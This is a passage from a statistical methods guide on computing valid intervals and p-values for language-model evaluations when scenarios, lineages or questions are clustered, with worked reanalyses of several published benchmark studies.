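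The crossed bootstrap draws both factors independently:

1. Draw three lineages with replacement from each group.
2. Separately, draw eight scenarios with replacement, and use the same eight for every drawn lineage.
3. Build a new table from the results of every drawn lineage in every drawn scenario.
4. Calculate the gap between the two groups in the new table.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the gaps.

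If a lineage is drawn twice and a scenario three times, the result for that pair counts six times. Some other pairs won't appear. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) recommends the same procedure for psychology experiments in which every participant responds to items from a shared set.

The MultiBERTs paper introduced a version of this method for language models, the Multi-Bootstrap, in 2021. MultiBERTs is a set of 25 copies of BERT, an older language model, trained from different random starting points. The Multi-Bootstrap resamples copies and test examples independently. Its interval therefore applies to new copies trained by the same recipe and to new test examples, but not to models from other lineages.

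### Why no crossed bootstrap is exact

McCullagh proved that if a resampling scheme's draws don't depend on the values in the data, it can't give a reliably correct variance for the average of a crossed table, even with unlimited rows and columns. The variance from any such bootstrap is a sum of squares and products of the data values, and it can never be negative. But every formula of that form that gives the right answer in large tables involves a subtraction and comes out negative for some datasets, so no such bootstrap can match one. The proof doesn't cover schemes whose draws depend on the data. McCullagh thought it very unlikely that one simple scheme of that kind would work but couldn't rule it out.

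In practice the error is often small. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied the method of drawing rows and columns independently and found that it usually errs towards caution, even when many cells are empty and some rows vary more than others. For a complete table with $R$ rows and $C$ columns, Owen (2011), in *Bootstrapping r-Fold Tensor Data*, compares the approximate variances from drawing single cells and from drawing rows and columns:

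$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{true variance} &= \frac{\sigma_A^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{RC} \\
\text{drawing cells} &\approx \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_E^2}{RC} \\
\text{drawing rows and columns} &\approx \frac{\sigma_A^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{C} + \frac{3\sigma_E^2}{RC}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance between rows, $\sigma_B^2$ the variance between columns and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance specific to single cells. Resampling both rows and columns counts the cell variance three times: once through the row averages, once through the column averages and once through the individual cells. In the worst case, where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are both zero, the estimated variance is three times too large and the interval about 1.7 times too wide.

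Resampling single cells can produce a much larger error. Owen's example was the Netflix dataset, in which 480,189 customers gave 100 million ratings to 17,770 films. On average, a rating shares its film with about 56,200 ratings, so a bootstrap over ratings could understate the variance due to films by a factor of that size. Owen also tested whether people rate films lower on Tuesdays (3.596 stars on average) than on Sundays (3.616). In ten crossed resamples of films and customers, the difference averaged about eight times its standard deviation, so even this small difference was too large to attribute to the particular films and customers in the data.

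Owen and Eckles extended the results to any number of crossed factors. With three factors, such as lineages, scenarios and judges, the method can count the variance specific to single cells up to seven times. It is still only mildly conservative if most of the variation is between the levels of the separate factors.

These results assume that no single row or column holds much of the data. In the rating-stage study, each lineage holds a third of its group's data, so the variance estimates are no longer conservative. Adapting McCullagh's exact formula for a complete table to the gap between two groups gives these expected variances, in squared points.

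| Source of variation | True variance of the gap | Expected from the crossed bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Lineages | 34.3 | 22.9 |
| Group gap across scenarios | 43.8 | 38.3 |
| Lineage by scenario, with run noise | 8.3 | 17.7 |
| Total | 86.4 | 78.9 |
| Standard error | 9.3 points | 8.9 points |

The crossed bootstrap doubles the smallest part of the variance but leaves out a third of the variance due to lineages, because three lineages drawn with replacement from the same three vary less than three new ones would. With so few lineages, it may therefore understate the total variance.

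### Two-way clustered standard errors

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, give a formula that allows for both kinds of clustering without a crossed bootstrap:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{two-way}} = \text{Var}_{\text{lineage}} + \text{Var}_{\text{scenario}} - \text{Var}_{\text{lineage} \times \text{scenario}}$$

The first term is the variance clustered on lineages alone, and the second is the variance clustered on scenarios alone. Both terms include runs that share a lineage and a scenario, so we subtract the third term, the variance clustered on each combination of the two, to avoid counting them twice. With the assumed components, the variance is 42.7 + 52.1 − 8.3 = 86.4, and its square root is the 9.3 points found above.

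Most statistical software can calculate the three terms separately. For software that can't, Cameron and colleagues suggest running three cluster bootstraps, one that draws lineages, one that draws scenarios and one that draws lineage-scenario combinations. The researcher adds the first two variances and subtracts the third. This doesn't contradict McCullagh's proof, because the result combines three bootstrap variances and can be negative.

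Cameron and colleagues tested the formula on the earnings of 1.36 million American women over 21 years. They made up a law, assigned it at random to states and years, and tested whether it affected earnings. Since the law didn't exist, a sound test at the 5% level should find an effect about 5% of the time. A test that ignored clustering found one 93% of the time, and tests that accounted for only one kind of clustering found one more than 17% of the time. With two-way clustering, the rate was 8.9%.

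The formula assumes many lineages and many scenarios, so the third term needs particular care when there are few. Raw results for each combination also contain the general differences between lineages and between scenarios, so a variance clustered on combinations can subtract too much. For a small complete table, it is better to calculate the third term from the residual of each result after subtracting the averages for its lineage and for its group in that scenario. McCullagh gives an unbiased formula of this kind for a single table. The other two terms are then the squared standard errors from the t-test on lineages and from a t-test on the eight scenario gaps.

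If the total is negative, Cameron and colleagues suggest using the larger of the two one-way standard errors. They found negative totals mainly when there were very few clusters and no real need to cluster in both directions.

### Common mistakes

Resampling scenarios separately for each model is a mistake because it breaks the pairing. In the flattery study, if eight scenarios were drawn for model A and a separate eight for model B, some resampled datasets would compare A on the most provoking scenarios with B on the mildest. This raises the standard error from 8.3 to 10.3 points. Comparing two models' separately published intervals also loses the pairing. Those intervals can overlap even when one model scores higher in nearly every scenario.

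A more serious mistake is to resample runs within very few scenarios and call the result hierarchical. Suppose the researcher had tested only scenario 1, where A flattered in 22 of 25 runs and B in 7. A nested bootstrap would draw scenario 1 every time and resample only its runs. The interval for the gap would run from about 38 to 82 points, yet the gap in the other seven scenarios averages less than 10 points. With two scenarios, half of all draws contain the same scenario twice, and the interval still depends on how far apart the two scenarios' gaps are. A methods section that reports a hierarchical bootstrap should therefore give the number of units at each level.

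The opposite mistake is to resample a factor the researcher has declared fixed. If the claim about the rating stage covers only the eight scenarios tested, the correct standard error is 6.5 points, not 9.3. The mistake is easier to spot with two named models, A and B. If a researcher resampled them with replacement, half of the datasets would contain only one model, and there would be no gap to calculate.

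## Getting valid intervals and p-values from very few units

Resampling whole scenarios is the right choice for a claim about other scenarios, but the bootstrap relies on having many more than the eight in the flattery data. On those data it gave a 95% interval from 1 to 33 points, while the paired t-test gave −5 to 37. Both methods treat the scenario as the unit, and only the bootstrap interval excludes zero because there are so few scenarios.

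### Why intervals from few clusters are too narrow

The bootstrap interval is too narrow partly because its standard error is too small. The eight differences lie closer to their own average than to the true average, because their average is calculated from them. The bootstrap, like the clustered formula, doesn't correct for this, so its standard error is $\sqrt{7/8}$ times the t-test's.

The larger problem is that the bootstrap lacks the t-test's wider multiplier of 2.36. A percentile interval extends only about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, even though another eight scenarios from the same source could easily give a standard error of 6 points or 12.

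Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value over repeated studies. If the units' values are normally distributed, the t distribution gives the coverage of an interval that extends 1.96 bootstrap standard errors either side of the estimate.

| Independent units | t multiplier | Coverage of the uncorrected "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 75% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 85% |
| 8 | 2.36 | 89% |
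| 10 | 2.26 | 90% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 93% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 94% |

Clustered standard errors have the same bias. Didenko and colleagues cite about 50 clusters as a common minimum, and put the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8–12% for panels of 11 to 20 models. Few behaviour studies have 50 independently written scenarios, and none could find 50 independent lineages.

The t-test corrects both problems only if the average difference behaves as it would for bell-shaped data. That assumption would be safe with hundreds of scenarios, but here there are only eight, and two of them have differences of 60 and 48 points, so the result is worth checking with a method that doesn't need the assumption.

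### Flipping the signs

A sign-flip test replaces the bell curve with an assumption of symmetry. If the two models are equally prone to flattery, a scenario that gave a difference of +20 points could just as easily have given −20. The steps are:

1. Keep the sizes of the eight differences and list every way of giving each one a plus or a minus sign. There are $2^8 = 256$ ways.
2. Calculate the average difference for each pattern of signs.
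3. Count the patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed 16 points.

The p-value is the share of patterns that pass step 3. In the flattery data, a pattern passes if the differences of 60, 48 and 20 points all have the same sign and the smaller differences with the opposite sign add up to at most 12 points. Of the 256 patterns, 40 do, so p = 0.16. The t-test gave p = 0.11.

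The same test can produce an interval. The researcher subtracts a candidate gap, say 5 points, from all eight differences and repeats the test on the results. The 95% interval contains every candidate with a p-value above 0.05. Here it runs from about −3 to 39 points. It is almost as wide as the t-test's interval but is shifted slightly higher, because the large differences are all positive.

The design of a behaviour study does not guarantee that differences between models are symmetric around their mean. Suppose model A flatters 5 points less than model B in 90% of scenarios and 45 points more in the other 10%, so that the average gap is zero. A study of eight randomly chosen scenarios would have a 43% chance of including none from the 10%. With enough runs to measure each gap precisely, all eight differences would then be close to −5, and the sign-flip test would give p = 0.008, wrongly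 suggesting that A flatters less on average. The t-test would fail in the same way. No test can account for a rare kind of scenario that is missing from the data, which matters for traits such as deception that may appear only under unusual conditions.

The sign-flip test also has a minimum p-value. The observed pattern and its mirror image always count as extreme, so with $S$ scenarios

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^S}.$$

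With five scenarios, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.063, so the test couldn't reach 0.05 even if A flattered 60 points more than B in all five. With six scenarios, the minimum falls to 0.031, which requires all six differences to have the same sign. A researcher who fixed the expected direction before collecting data can use a one-sided test, which halves these minimums.

A t-test has no lower limit on its p-value, so it can give a very small one with only three units. In the comparison of checkpoints before and after the rating stage, the increases of 11, 16 and 15 points gave p = 0.01. A sign-flip test on the same increases gives 0.25, the lowest value it can give with three units. The t-test's p-value is lower only because the test assumes a normal distribution, which three numbers can't confirm. The result is still encouraging, but adding a fourth and fifth lineage would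 be far more useful than the p-value of 0.01 suggests.

### Regrouping the lineages

To compare groups of lineages, the researcher permutes the group labels instead of the signs. If the rating stage has no effect, any three of the six lineages could equally well have been the ones with the stage. The researcher calculates the gap for each of the 20 ways to choose three lineages from six.

Four of the 20 groupings have a gap of at least 14 points, so p = 0.20. They are the observed grouping, one that swaps lineages C and D and has a slightly wider gap, and the same two with the group labels reversed. The t-test on the same six averages gave p = 0.10.

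With three lineages in each group, the lowest p-value this test can produce is 0.10, however large the gap. With four in each group, there are 70 groupings and the minimum falls to 0.029. When only one lineage has the feature, the minimum is one divided by the total number of lineages, so a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 lineages without it.

If developers choose the rating stage for a whole lineage at a time, regrouping the 24 models individually would give a p-value that is far too low, like that of the t-test on models. There are 2.7 million ways to regroup them, so the minimum p-value would no longer matter, but most of these groupings split lineages between the two groups, which could never happen in that case.

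Nor can permuting the labels correct for other differences between the developers who chose the rating stage and those who didn't.

### A simulation with clustered questions

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, used simulations to find out which intervals keep their promised coverage in small language-model evaluations. One of their experiments concerned questions that come in clusters, such as several questions about the same passage. Each simulated dataset started with an overall success rate $\theta$, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and a number $d$ that controlled how alike the clusters were. Each cluster $t$ then received its own rate, and each question in it a right or wrong answer:

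$$d \sim \text{Gamma}(1,1), \qquad \theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(d\theta,\ d(1-\theta)\bigr), \qquad y_{i,t} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\theta_t)$$

A large $d$ keeps the cluster rates close to $\theta$, and a small one scatters them towards 0 and 1.

They drew 100 values of $\theta$ and generated 200 datasets for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. For every dataset, they calculated standard, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, with and without an allowance for clusters, and two intervals designed for independent yes/no data. Only the Bayesian interval that allowed for clusters reached its nominal coverage at every sample size. The interval based on Miller's clustered standard error had coverage below the nominal level when there were few questions.

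This is good evidence against using large-sample formulas on small clustered datasets. It is weaker evidence that the Bayesian interval will work on real datasets, because the interval assumed exactly the process that generated the data. When Bowyer and colleagues drew $\theta$ from other distributions, coverage stayed close to nominal, but they don't describe a similar check for $d$, which determines how much clusters differ.

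The assumption about $d$ is strong. The intraclass correlation in this process is $1/(d+1)$, so half of the simulated datasets had a correlation above 0.59. In the flattery study it was 0.27 for model A, and only 7% of the simulated datasets would have had one that low. Model B's correlation of 0.06 would almost never occur. Analysing B with the same assumption would tend to overstate how much scenarios differ and make the interval too wide.

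Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method designed for such data. A t-test on cluster averages is a reasonable candidate, but they didn't include it in this experiment. They did try t-based intervals for comparing two models on independent questions. Coverage improved, but with few questions the intervals were more than 1 wide, and they dismissed them as useless because an interval from 0 to 1 would always be correct. That is too harsh, because the difference between two rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so an interval slightly wider than 1 still excludes nearly half the possible values. The width also mainly reflects how little information the data contain.

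When a trait never appears in the data, a bootstrap interval has zero width. In the rental-scam study by Xu and colleagues, one model never intervened in any of 20 scenario families, so the family bootstrap gave an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent yes/no data, avoids this problem. For zero successes in $n$ observations, its upper limit is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. Counting each family as one observation gives an interval from 0% to 16%, so the model might intervene in up to 16% of families like these.

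### The wild cluster bootstrap

A sign-flip test is simple when each scenario contributes one difference. If the researcher also wants to adjust for prompt length, or scenarios have unequal numbers of runs, a regression on all the runs is more convenient. The wild cluster bootstrap extends sign-flipping to such a regression. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed it in 2008, in a different paper from their work on two-way clustering, and MacKinnon and Webb later studied its behaviour when clusters differ greatly in size. For a gap between two models, the steps are:

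1. Fit the regression and divide the estimated gap by its clustered standard error. This gives a t statistic.
2. Fit the regression again with the gap forced to zero, and save each run's residual, the difference between the observed and the fitted value.
3. Toss a coin for each scenario. On heads, keep all of its residuals as they are. On tails, reverse the sign of every residual in that scenario.
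4. Add the residuals back to the fitted values from step 2. The new dataset has no true gap between the models, but runs of the same scenario still resemble one another.
5. Calculate the t statistic for the new dataset as in step 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of the new t statistics that are at least as far from zero as the original.

Every scenario appears exactly once in every new dataset, unlike in the ordinary cluster bootstrap. Comparing t statistics also removes much of the bias caused by a standard error that is too small, because the standard errors of the new datasets are too small in the same way.

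With very few clusters, the wild cluster bootstrap can produce few distinct datasets. Eight clusters with one coin toss each give only 256 possible results, so 10,000 repetitions merely repeat the same datasets. On the flattery data, the bootstrap is identical to the sign-flip test and gives p = 0.16. On the six lineages, 8 of the 64 possible patterns are as extreme as the data, so p = 0.125. A common variant chooses among six multipliers instead of two, which produces more distinct datasets but doesn't add lineages.

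The method also fails when only one or two lineages have the feature of interest. A regression fits the average of a single such lineage exactly, so the clustered standard error captures no variation among lineages with the feature. The version described above then almost never detects an effect, while the version that skips the restriction in step 2 detects one far too often.

### Founder names as clusters

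*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) used the wild cluster bootstrap in an easier setting, with 36 clusters. Language models read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, while the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names, six per origin, signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins. In each audit, a model made 5,400 decisions.

Facchini calculates intervals from individual decisions but uses names as the unit for the tests, because the conclusions should hold for founders with other names. The first audit of GPT-4.1 supports that choice, since average investments for names of the same gender and origin had a standard deviation of €4,643, while sampling noise alone would produce €2,677.

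The two levels can lead to different conclusions. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than founders with White American names. A year later, the difference had disappeared under the same model identifier. At the decision level, the interval for this change is −0.42 to −0.19, and the p-value is below 0.001 after correcting for testing nine effects. The test on names gives p = 0.015 before that correction and 0.13 after it. The premium for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the corrected p-value for that change is 0.029 at the decision level and 0.59 at the other level.

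When names were the unit, none of the nine changes was significant on its own, and the smallest detectable change in an effect of origin was 1.6 to 2 times as large as with decisions. A joint test of all nine, also clustered on names, gave p = 0.005, so Facchini rightly concludes that the overall pattern changed without claiming to know which effects did. But a reader who looks only at the intervals would take the French result as settled. It would be better to base the intervals on names too, so that they support the same claim as the tests.

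For the elite premium, even 36 names may be the wrong count. The study compares Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua with three less prestigious universities in the same countries. In the first audit of GPT-4.1, the premium was €29,269 for the American pair, €16,986 for the British and €4,596 for the Chinese. Facchini restricts the term "elite education" to this contrast, which makes universities a fixed factor. A claim about elite universities in general would rest on three units, and a t-test on the three premiums gives p = 0.14.

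The number of repetitions can also limit a p-value, as it did in another of Facchini's analyses. That analysis used 999 bootstrap datasets, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.001, which a correction for 36 tests raised to 0.036. Two effects had exactly this value, and their p-values might have been much lower with more repetitions. Adding repetitions can solve this problem with 36 names but not with eight scenarios.

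### Bayesian models and the spread between lineages

A hierarchical model estimates all levels of the data together. It assumes, for example, that the true averages of lineages with a rating stage follow a bell curve, and it estimates the centre and spread of that curve. In a Bayesian version, the researcher specifies a prior for each unknown quantity, which is a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the data. The result is a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and priors are right.

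*HiBayES*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a software framework for fitting such models to language-model evaluations. It can handle unequal numbers of items without discarding any, and tasks that language models always or never solve. In a comparison of two language models across several subject areas, its estimates of the differences were similar to those from t-tests, but it gave more detail about the uncertainty at each level. UK AISI presents the approach as well suited to small datasets, where conventional methods are unreliable.

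A Bayesian multilevel model is reasonable when individual scenarios have few runs, because it can use information from the other scenarios to stabilise each estimate. It is less convincing when there are few lineages. Six lineages provide very little information about how much lineages vary, so the prior on that variation largely determines the width of the interval.

The rating-stage data show how large the effect can be. The intervals below come from a simple model that treats the six lineage averages as exact and puts flat priors on the two group averages. Only the prior on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of lineages within a group, differs between rows. The observed value is 8 points.

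| Prior on the spread between lineages | 95% interval for the 14-point gap |
|---|---|
| Probably below 5 points, almost certainly below 10 | 1 to 27 |
| Probably below 10 points, almost certainly below 20 | −2 to 30 |
| Proportional to $1/\sigma$ | −4 to 32 |
| All values equally plausible | −10 to 38 |

(The priors in the first two rows are half-normal distributions with scales of 5 and 10 points, where "probably" means 68% and "almost certainly" 95%.)

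The third row reproduces the t-test. A researcher who expected lineages to be fairly similar would conclude that the rating stage makes a difference, while one who had no expectation would not. Neither prior is absurd. With 20 lineages in each group and the same observed spread, the choice of prior would change the interval's width by only a few percent.

Andrew Gelman warned in 2006 that priors intended to be neutral can strongly influence the estimate of such a spread when there are few groups. He recommended a prior that favours moderate values but still allows large ones, such as the half-Cauchy distribution. It is sensible to base its scale on how much lineages differed on similar traits in earlier studies, and to choose it before seeing the results. The researcher should repeat the analysis with a prior half as wide and one twice as wide. If the conclusion changes, as it does here,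 the paper should include all three intervals.

### Leaving out one unit at a time

Many papers check a result by repeating the analysis, leaving out one scenario or model at a time. In the flattery study, the gap stays positive whichever scenario is dropped, ranging from 9.7 points without scenario 1 to 19.4 without scenario 7. In the rating-stage study, the gap ranges from 10 to 18 points, depending on which lineage is left out.

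This result offers limited reassurance, since neither gap is statistically significant. The datasets in this check share almost all their data, so their results are bound to be similar. Removing one scenario could change the sign of the flattery gap only if that scenario's difference were larger than the sum of all eight. Removing scenarios one at a time also misses pairs that are influential together, such as scenarios 1 and 2 here.

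Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, give a clear example. They estimated whether a final check on completed work helps less for models that are already better at detecting failures. With six models, the coefficient was 0.18. It stayed positive when they dropped any one of the models, with values from 0.15 to 0.51. But they also calculated a jackknife standard error, which uses the leave-one-out results $\hat\theta_{(i)}$ to estimate uncertainty:

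$$SE_{\text{jackknife}} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat\theta_{(i)} - \bar\theta\bigr)^2}$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is the average of the leave-one-out results, and the factor $n-1$ compensates for how similar those results are to each other. The standard error was 0.28 and p = 0.54, so six results with the same sign were almost no evidence. For the flattery data, the formula gives a standard error of 8.9 points, exactly the same as the t-test.

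Leave-one-out checks are more useful for showing which units a result depends on. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) either a prewritten plan or shuffled text of the same length. Across four models, the plan raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. The estimate stayed positive whichever model they left out, but the interval included zero when that model was DeepSeek Flash or Qwen. Those two models gained about 13 points each, while one of the others gained 4 and the other lost 1.

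They resampled only tasks, so their interval applies only to these four models. For a claim about other models, a t-test on the four gains gives p = 0.13. The p-value is this high because the effect varies widely between models, as the leave-one-out results had suggested.

An influential unit is worth investigating, but its influence alone doesn't justify leaving it out of the reported result. Checking for influential units also can't reveal a weakness that all the units share, such as a single author for every scenario.

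### Methods by number of units

The t-test is a good default for most small studies. A sign-flip or permutation test is a good addition once there are enough units for it to produce a p-value as low as 0.05. If the two tests disagree, the paper should report both. The counts below are of independent units, after merging scenarios or lineages that share a source.

| Units | Interval | Test | Further steps |
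|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scenario, or 1 lineage per group | Runs only, for that scenario or those lineages | None for a wider claim | Name the scenario or models in the claim |
| 2 scenarios, or 2 lineages per group | t interval, usually too wide to be useful | None worth relying on | Show each unit's result |
| 3–5 scenarios, or 3 lineages per group | t interval | t-test; sign-flip and permutation tests can't reach 0.05 | Show each unit's result; if using a Bayesian model, vary the prior on the spread |
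| 6–10 scenarios, or 4–5 lineages per group | t interval or sign-flip interval | t-test with a sign-flip or permutation test | Use the wild cluster bootstrap if the analysis needs a regression; leave out one unit at a time |
| 11–50 scenarios, or 6–25 lineages per group | t interval, or clustered standard error with a t multiplier | t-test or wild cluster bootstrap | Expect percentile intervals to be slightly too narrow |
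| More than 50 scenarios, or more than 25 lineages per group | Clustered standard error or cluster bootstrap | Any test that uses the right clusters | Check that no single cluster holds much of the data |

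## Published results before and after clustering

Clustering made the result in the invented flattery example much less certain. In published results, clustering can triple a standard error, leave it almost unchanged or even make a difference clearer.

### Maths questions and their variants

In 2025, Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They changed the names and numbers to make 50 variants of each question, and called the resulting set of 5,000 GSM-Symbolic. They reported that 25 models were consistently less accurate on the variants than on the original questions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning abilities.

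Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of these models and tested each model's drop with the template as the unit of analysis. They fitted a mixed-effects model with a random intercept for each template, then refitted it to 2,000 datasets made by drawing whole templates with replacement. Each drawn template included its original question and all 50 variants.

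Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change was −5.3 points. The drop was significant for eight models when each was tested alone, but only for phi-2 after a Holm correction for testing 20 models.

Only two of the 20 drops are significant when we apply the usual test for two percentages to the published accuracies and treat all 5,100 answers as independent, so clustering isn't the reason that so few are significant. These are the results for the eight models.

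| Model | Original questions | Variants | Change | p-value, answers as units | p-value, templates as units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | −20.3 points | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | −8.5 | 0.059 | 0.025 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | −8.2 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | −7.9 | 0.11 | 0.024 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87% | 79.4% | −7.6 | 0.063 | 0.013 |
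| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | −7.6 | 0.13 | 0.026 |
| gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | −7.0 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 82% | 75.1% | −6.9 | 0.11 | 0.042 |

The test on answers makes two errors with opposite effects. It counts 50 variants of one template as 50 unrelated questions, which makes the variants' average look too precise. It also ignores that every template appears on both sides of the comparison, so differences in difficulty between templates count as noise. The second error is larger because the original questions supply only 100 answers and most of the noise comes from them. Drawing whole templates restores the pairing and makes the drops clearer.

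Długosz and colleagues first took their p-values from a single fit of the mixed model. The single fit and the bootstrap differed on significance for 14 of 132 estimated effects, 11 of which were significant only in the single fit. Five of the 11 came from fits that hadn't converged properly. A missing random slope for the drop might explain some of the others, though Długosz and colleagues didn't test this.

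They conclude that the drop is much less common than Mirzadeh and colleagues implied. But the number of significant results is a poor measure of how common it is. Every significant drop was at least 6.9 points and no non-significant drop was larger than 7.1, so the tests could only detect drops of about 7 points or more. A drop of 5 points may well be real without being significant.

A claim about models in general needs a different unit, the developer. The average drop was 3.9 points for Google's nine models, 4.9 for Mistral's five, 7.3 for Meta's two and 8.0 for Microsoft's four. A t-test on these four averages gives p = 0.008, although with four units it relies heavily on assuming a normal distribution. This is fairly good evidence that other developers' models of that period would also have done worse on the variants of these 100 questions.

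All the models answered the same questions, so if the variants are harder for some incidental reason, every model's accuracy will tend to fall. A drop across all the models therefore isn't evidence about its cause. Długosz and colleagues found, for example, that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. When they controlled for this, four of the eight drops were no longer significant. Clustering can't correct for a difference like this, because it affects the whole set of variants.

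They also tried four other prompt formats on the eight models. Two formats reworded the example solutions in the prompt, one of them with headings for the given quantities and the target, and two asked for Python code. Only 4 of the 32 combinations of model and format produced a significant drop, and five of the eight models had no significant drop with any new format. After correction, only 2 combinations remained significant. The drop for phi-2 was 8 points with the simpler rewording and 17 with the headings, but it had no significant drop with either code format.

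Some of these drops would probably have shrunk anyway. Długosz and colleagues retested only the models whose drops had been significant the first time, and results chosen that way tend to be overestimates. Retesting all 20 models would have shown how much of the change came from the prompts.

The study reports new accuracies, so it is not purely a reanalysis of old data. They differ from those of Mirzadeh and colleagues by up to 27 points, perhaps because the model versions had changed. All 20 models are small and by now old, so the study is more useful as an example of method than as evidence about current systems.

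### Three benchmarks measured in 2024

In 2024, Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage. MGSM has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, so the ten versions of a question form a cluster.

| Benchmark | Questions per cluster | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied intraclass correlation |
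|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16.4 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The last column comes from solving the design effect for the correlation, with $m$ questions in each cluster:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{ratio}^2 - 1}{m - 1}$$

This treats all clusters as equally large, so the correlations are approximate.

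DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests, but DROP has about five times as many questions per passage, and its questions about one passage resemble one another much more than RACE-H's do. These two differences contribute about equally to the gap between the tests' ratios. DROP's ratio would fall to about 1.5 if it had RACE-H's 3.3 questions per passage, and RACE-H's would rise to about 1.5 if it had DROP's 16.4.

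These ratios apply to a single model's score. They don't show how much clustering would change a comparison between two models, because a difficult passage may lower both scores by a similar amount.

### MMLU by question or by subject

A result from the Open LLM Leaderboard shows how large that difference can be. The leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks, including MMLU, which has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined whether a model's lead would still be convincing if its developer had privately tested many variants and submitted only the best.

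The main analysis treats each question as a unit. A second analysis, run as a check, resampled whole MMLU subjects and kept the question as the unit for the other five benchmarks. The top model's lead fell from 2.61 to 2.53 standard errors, so the standard error of the lead grew by only about 3%.

MMLU supplied about half of all the questions but counted for only a sixth of the average score. A benchmark with more questions adds less to the variance of the average, so MMLU contributed little to begin with. For example, when Yang and Chen tested five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model on MMLU and GSM8K alone, GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, produced 91% of the variance of the average.

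The other reason is that the scores are paired, and hard subjects tend to lower both models' scores. With subjects as units, the correlation between the top model's score and its rival's rose from 0.57 to 0.76. If the two scores are equally variable, each model's own standard error grew by about 38%, even though the standard error of the lead hardly changed.

The third-ranked lead lost its significance after clustering. It had been 1.81 standard errors, just above the 1.64 that a one-sided test requires. The choice of unit made no practical difference for nearly all of the leaderboard's 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers. Their median was 0.17 standard errors, and only three passed an uncorrected test even with questions as units.

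The choice of unit mattered more for the analysis of private variants. A developer gains little by picking the best of a model's variants if their scores are strongly correlated. Among the five Qwen versions, the median correlation between scores was 0.46 with questions as units and 0.92 with subjects as units.

Yang and Chen use 27 variants as a reference point because Meta reportedly tested that many before releasing Llama 4, although on a different leaderboard. The top lead would withstand 27 variants only if every pair of them had a correlation of at least 0.69 with questions as units, or 0.86 with subjects. The Qwen median is below the requirement with questions as units and above it with subjects. This comparison is inconclusive because the requirement applies to the least similar pair in a family that nobody outside the developer has seen. But it does show that changing the unit can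 affect a conclusion that depends on correlations, even when the standard error barely changes.

### Software tasks by repository

Clustering seems to make the ranking more certain on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 GitHub repositories. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) analysed 173 systems, each a model with the software that lets it work on code. They resampled the tasks thousands of times and ranked the systems each time. They then grouped neighbouring systems into a tier if the middle 80% of their ranks shared at least one rank.

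The leading tier had 13 systems with tasks as units. It had 12 when tasks were drawn separately within each repository, which keeps the mix of repositories roughly fixed, and 4 with whole repositories as units.

Clustering can reduce uncertainty, as it did for GPT-4.1-mini in the rental-scam study, if the gaps between systems vary from task to task but have a similar average in every repository.

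But Xu and colleagues also changed the size of the resamples. Their bootstrap over tasks draws 268 tasks, because theory favours smaller resamples when several systems are nearly tied. Their bootstrap over repositories, a wild cluster bootstrap, uses all 500 tasks. Averages over 268 tasks are about 1.4 times as noisy as averages over 500, so the ranks vary more and the tiers tend to be larger, whatever the unit of analysis.

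Results for another version of the benchmark suggest that the size of the resamples explains much of the fall. The paper also estimates how many points of the top score are due to luck, and adjusts for the size of the resample. On SWE-bench Multilingual, clustering by repository raised this estimate from 1.50 to 1.72 points, which suggests more noise, yet the leading tier shrank from nine systems to seven. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate barely moved, from 1.12 to 1.16 points.

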